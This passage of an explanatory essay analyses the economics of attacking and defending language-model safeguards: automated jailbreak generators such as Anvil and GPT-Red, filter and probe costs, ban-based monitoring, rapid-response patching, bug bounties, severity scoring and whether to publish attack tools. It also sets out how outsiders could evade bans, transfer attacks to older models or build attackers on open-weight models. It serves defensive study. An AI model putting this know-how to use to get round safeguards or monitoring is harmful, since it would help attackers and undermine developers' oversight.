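If the price per request stays the same, the cost per success rises by the same factor as the number of requests. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives a rough estimate of the share of weaknesses the new filters closed. If Anvil searched at random and all weaknesses were equally easy to find, a 3.4-fold rise in cost on Opus 5.5 would mean the filters had closed about 71% of them, and a threefold rise on Fable 5.1 would mean about 67%. But repairs probably remove the easiest weaknesses first, so fewer repairs could produce the same increase.

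Anvil also made the defender's testing faster. Anthropic stored 79 sessions that paired a task with a strategy known to work, which cut the time to test a new filter from about a day to three hours. The team could then compare more versions of the filter before choosing one.

The filters' improvement looked much larger against fixed attacks than against Anvil. When Anthropic replayed a set of old attacks, the share that the filters missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a factor of almost 80. Against an attacker that could adapt, the improvement was only about threefold.

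In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. This is better evidence than a laboratory test because the people making the attempts had their own goals and methods. Anthropic says it made other improvements during the same period, so Anvil can't be credited with the whole drop. A rate based on detected attempts would also miss any extraction that nobody noticed.

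A count of successes also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. In a proposal for rating jailbreak severity, Anthropic observes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others make a model much more dangerous. If new filters triple the cost of serious jailbreaks but leave trivial ones as cheap as before, the average cost per success may hardly change even though users are safer. Developers should therefore track the cost of serious successes separately.

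### What the defence costs

An attacker pays only for attacks, but a developer that filters its product pays to check every request, including the harmless ones that make up nearly all of its traffic. Suppose a request costs one cent to answer, filtering adds 10% to that cost, and one request in 100,000 is a serious attack. Each check then costs a tenth of a cent, so the developer spends $100 on checks for each serious attack. If the attacker spends ten cents on that request, the developer spends 1,000 times as much.

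Better design can reduce both the extra compute a defense uses and the number of harmless requests it refuses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check users' messages and the model's answers. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of extra compute. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used a moderate amount of extra compute. Anthropic reported similar robustness for this version, though on automatically generated tests.

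The filters judged the two sides of a conversation separately. This was a weakness because, as Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, an answer can look innocent until someone reads it alongside the question. Anthropic replaced the separate filters with one that reads both. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter about safety research, this cut the serious weaknesses that testers found from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, which raised the attacker's effort from about 53,000 queries per discovery to 111,000.

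Running a large filter on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic added a cheap first check. This check, called a probe, is a simple calculation on the internal values that the model produces anyway while it writes an answer. Only exchanges that look suspicious to the probe go to the larger filter. The average cost per exchange is then

probe cost + share passed on × large filter's cost

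If the large filter uses 50% as much compute as the model, the probe uses 0.2% as much, and the probe passes 2% of exchanges to the large filter, then filtering uses an average of 0.2% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.2% of the model's compute. This is about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the large filter on every exchange.

These figures are invented, but the real saving was of the same order. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the finished system used less than a fortieth of the extra compute that the filter for whole exchanges needed. The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for the 2025 version. On ten million harmless requests a day, those rates would mean 5,000 interruptions instead of 38,000. In more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that reliably got highly detailed answers to all the target questions about weapons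 of mass destruction.

The new system therefore made attacks more expensive and defence cheaper at the same time, which nobody could have predicted from any slope for extra spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technology that lets both sides invest more in the same contest from technology that changes how much a given investment achieves. The probe and Anvil are both of the second type. Given Anvil's results, 1,700 hours of human effort is also a poor guide to how long the best automated attackers would need.

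Training a model to resist attacks can take far more compute than filtering, as GPT-Red's training did, and image recognition shows that the last few points of robustness can be unaffordable on any realistic budget. But developers can spread these costs over many users. A company that earns billions from a model can afford a defence that costs much more than any single attack, provided the defence doesn't slow the product or annoy customers.

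### When a higher cost deters an attacker

Under Herley's profit condition, someone who attacks for money stops when a success costs more than it sells for. If a success against Opus 5.5 costs $900 instead of $263, an attacker who can sell the result for $500 stops. One who can sell it for $5,000 continues, but earns $4,100 instead of $4,737.

How many attacks this prevents depends on how much the targets are worth. Suppose the number of targets worth more than a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, so there are half as many worth over $2,000 as over $1,000. A 3.4-fold rise in cost then makes about 71% of previously profitable targets unprofitable, and a 28-fold rise makes 96% unprofitable. The remaining targets are the most valuable ones, so total harm falls by a smaller percentage than the number of attacks. Some attackers will also move to a competitor's model with weaker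 safeguards, which helps the developer but not the public.

Cheaper attack tools can cancel these gains. If a profit-seeking attacker replaced manual work with a system as efficient as Anvil, the number of requests per success could fall by far more than new filters have raised it. A developer therefore has to compare the cost of today's best attack with that of last year's. The table compares the cost of one fixed attack tool against two versions of a filter, so it shows only how much the defender has improved.

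A higher price has much less effect on an attacker who needs only one success and doesn't care about profit. Suppose safeguards raise the average number of tries per success from 1,000 to 28,000. At ten cents a try, the average cost of a success rises from $100 to $2,800. A terrorist group or a government could easily spend $10,000, which buys 100,000 tries and a 97% chance of at least one success if every try is equally likely to work.

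The extra tries matter more if the provider is watching for attacks. Suppose each failed try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the attacker banned. An attacker who needs 1,000 tries on average has a 50% chance of succeeding before being banned, but one who needs 28,000 has only a 3.4% chance. The second attacker could keep opening new accounts, but would need about 29 on average, while the first would need two. In this calculation, doubling the number of tries an attack needs helps almost exactly as much as doubling the chance of catching each failure, so a developer can spend its next dollar on whichever is cheaper.

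This monitoring doesn't work on a model that people can download and run themselves, because nobody else sees their failed attempts. The attacker's only cost is computing. Extra spending on robustness can still deter people who want a quick profit, but anyone determined to get one dangerous answer can keep searching until their money runs out.

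## Who has the best attacker and who moves last

The value of an attack generator depends on what its owner can see of the target and how quickly the other side responds. Two attackers with the same budget and technique can get very different results if one can see a filter's scores and the other sees only refusals. Attackers also gain less from a vulnerability if the developer can fix it the same day.

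### Committing first and replying later

When a developer releases a model, it commits to a defence, and attackers then choose attacks that suit it. Economists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The leader should choose the option that leaves it best off after the follower's best reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* takes its title from this order of play.

The trade-off game from the discussion of co-training shows how much the order of moves matters. A developer that must release one fixed defence should guard against attack A. Attackers will then use B and succeed 50% of the time, whereas if the developer guarded against B, they would use A and succeed 70% of the time. If the developer could see the attack before choosing a defence, attackers would succeed only 10% of the time.

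A developer that can patch its product is somewhere between these cases. Suppose it switches defences r hours after attackers find an opening, and attackers then need a hours to switch attacks. The success rate alternates between 10% and either 50% or 70%, and its average is

(60r + 10a) / (r + a)

| Repair time | Time attackers need to switch | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | 53% |
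| 6 hours | 5 days | 12% |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 48% |

If repairs take 30 days, the developer would do slightly better to leave its guard against A in place. Repairs within six hours work very well against attackers who need days, but a generator that needs only two hours removes most of that gain. That speed is realistic for the best systems, since Anvil was about that fast in the cybersecurity tests. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because the developer drops its old defence whenever it adopts a new one. If it could keep both, attackers would have to find something new each time.

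### What a developer can keep to itself

A developer can query its own model as often as it likes with no risk of a ban, and it can see numbers that outsiders usually can't. Wallace and colleagues often show GPT-Red the probabilities the target gave to the words it wrote, so GPT-Red can tell even from a failed draft whether the attack is getting closer. Anvil can probe the filters' scores, and 智东西 reports that more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the edge of what a filter would allow. An outsider would normally learn only whether each attempt got through.

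Human testers benefit from this access too. American and British government testers found flaws faster when Anthropic gave them its filters' scores and unprotected versions of its models. The testers also built an automated system that turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

But the developer has less time. Anthropic expects attackers to spend weeks or months on a released model, while its own tests have to fit into the hours or days before release. A developer can partly make up for this by running many copies of its own attacker in parallel. A hundred copies put in as many hours in two days as one copy does in more than six months, although they can't learn from each other's results as easily.

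The developer also decides who may use its attacker. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it sells. According to its post on the work, this keeps the malicious abilities it trained into GPT-Red away from hostile users, while the models it sells still become more robust. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports more dramatically that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous for anyone else to use. Its creators also doubt that others could easily copy it, since building it took them more than a year and a huge amount of computing power.

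Keeping an attack generator private doesn't stop others from finding the same attacks. The best-known attack GPT-Red found, the fake chain-of-thought attack, was new to OpenAI when it appeared. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently and described it in *Prompt injection as role confusion* (2026), some months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red.

Outsiders who tried to build their own Anvil on a commercial model would run into safeguards like Claude's, which blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic left them on. At that rate, an outsider would need about 33 sessions on average to get one past the safeguards, and the provider could see all the failures. If each blocked session carried a 10% risk of a ban, the outsider would have a 24% chance of getting a session through before losing the account. Even then, that session might not produce a working attack.

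### What outsiders can get anyway

This protection lasts only while the safeguards on the attacking model hold. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. One person who gets past the safeguards can therefore sell the resulting tool to many others who couldn't have got past them on their own.

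Attackers can also avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In September 2026 the data company Scale AI sent six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks, all written by people and using 20 tactics to get the model to cooperate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave usable offensive help on 44% of the requests. Every closed model from a leading developer did so on less than 16%, and two of them on less than 1%.

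The comparison measures willingness to help with hacking, which is only indirect evidence of willingness to write jailbreaks. Each request was also a single message, so the closed models might refuse less often if someone kept trying. But the owner of an open-weight model can also keep trying, with no provider watching, and can train away any remaining refusals.

Researchers already build attackers this way. *Conartist* (2026) describes an agent that attacks other agents over several steps, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the attacking model. Its test contains 576 attack cases in settings such as email, databases and code repositories. Ready-made software is also improving, so somebody with little experience of jailbreaks can now start from a working system. The Italian tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 mentioned earlier used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit. According to *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak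 Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), HackAgent runs an attacking model against a target with a chosen jailbreak method and scores the replies, and the tests covered 7,826 harmful requests.

A weaker attacking model is still a handicap, since Anvil usually did better with more capable versions of Claude. Attacks that transfer between models reduce it, because an outsider can develop attacks on a model they run themselves and then use them on another. Old models are especially vulnerable to transferred attacks. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several versions of GPT-5 and found that the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. A developer that keeps selling an old model gives attackers an easy target for what they learned on newer ones.

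Outsiders can sometimes practise on a copy of the whole product before attacking the real one. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the office vending machine, but OpenAI supplied it. An outsider would have to build the copy from guesswork, which would be fairly easy for a simple product made from publicly available parts and much harder for one with hidden filters.

### How quickly a developer can repair

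Retraining the model is the slowest repair but can remove the weakness itself. OpenAI reports that on its hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. That is fast for training, but attackers could use the older model's weaknesses during those months. Retraining can be quicker when the developer knows exactly what to fix. OpenAI took less than three weeks to correct the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, and did so before the public release.

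Filters are separate from the model, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* learn from examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. To cover a new threat, Anthropic changes the rules, generates new examples and retrains the filter. Testing a new version with the stored Anvil sessions adds only about three hours.

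An even quicker option is to make an existing filter stricter. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its filters block because they look too much like dangerous ones. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin can stop an attack before anyone fully understands it, but it also blocks more legitimate requests.

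Banning an account can take minutes, but it leaves the weakness in place for the next attacker and does little to stop someone who can easily open another account. Checking customers in advance makes a new account harder to get. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI planned a system in which only known, trusted partners could use its latest models for security work.

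In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how to repair filters faster. They assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through and asked how much a developer can learn from the first one it sees. In their method, a language model writes many variations of that example, and the developer trains a filter on them. With one example of each strategy, their best filter cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240 and the success rate of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15.

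These factors would probably be smaller against attackers who adapt. Anthropic's newer filters, for instance, improved far more against the company's fixed attacks than against Anvil. The method still gives defenders a good use for an attack generator after release. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red follows examples and general guidance about strategy, so OpenAI can give it one attack from a human tester and ask for variations.

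Developers have since made rapid response part of their normal plans. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards against help with weapons of mass destruction lists rapid response alongside filters, later review of conversations, access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, which includes watching forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. The bug bounty and threat intelligence matter because a developer can't start a repair until it knows about the attack. In the earlier example, r has to include the time before anyone notices, so if a six-hour repair starts after ten days of unnoticed attacks, r is ten days and six hours.

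### Paying outsiders for their attacks

Bug bounties shorten that delay by paying people to report what they find. Anthropic and HackerOne, a firm that manages bounties, ran a programme that offered up to $25,000 for a confirmed universal jailbreak of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the variety of methods participants used in an earlier challenge showed Anthropic which parts of its defences to re-examine.

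As defences improve, the same reward attracts fewer people. If a tester has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 200 hours, a $25,000 reward is worth $2,500 on average, or $12.50 an hour. If better filters cut the chance to 2%, the reward is worth only $2.50 an hour, and the developer would have to offer $125,000 to keep the work equally attractive. These chances are invented, but in one of Anthropic's recent cybersecurity tests, two teams of outside experts spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

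Prizes are rising. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, its platform for public red-teaming contests, with a prompt-injection competition worth $300,000, compared with $40,000 for the one in late 2025. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors. Gray Swan also runs private contests for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. The private contests give a developer some of the benefits of outside testing without giving everyone else the same access.

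Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, since participants have to set up the attack in a realistic environment. The new Arena therefore includes beginners' challenges and training certificates. If the pool keeps shrinking, developers will depend more on their own generators, even for the kinds of attack those generators miss.

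Developers also need to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
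- how easily an attacker could learn about it

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but they can't lower it.

A jailbreak can become less serious over time, because the first score depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, a jailbreak of a closed model matters less once open-weight models can do the same thing, although the public is no safer.

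### Whether to publish attackers

The last score, ease of discovery, affects whether researchers should publish their attacks. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential can score zero, while a public one gets the maximum, so publication can make the same jailbreak more severe on Anthropic's scale. Publishing an attack generator is riskier than reporting one jailbreak. A developer can try to fix the reported jailbreak, but a generator can also find weaknesses that nobody has reported. Developers also can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

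*ANCHOR* (2026), which presents an automated system for finding harmful behaviour in agents, acknowledges that others could use its strategies to get around safeguards. It still argues for publication because developers can then find and fix failures before anyone exploits them. Anthropic makes a similar case for responsible disclosure of ordinary software flaws, and security experts have long held that defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. Published generators also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Without the generator from Yin and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna would have looked much more robust than it was.

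The case for secrecy is strongest for generators that are expensive to reproduce. Training Slingshot would cost about $310 in rented computing, so withholding it would hardly slow a competent attacker, while publishing it gives small developers a useful test. Releasing GPT-Red would give attackers the product of one of OpenAI's largest training runs. OpenAI could instead let outside testers use it under supervision to check its results and try it on other companies' models. Developers of those models could then fix the weaknesses it found before attackers had a comparable generator.
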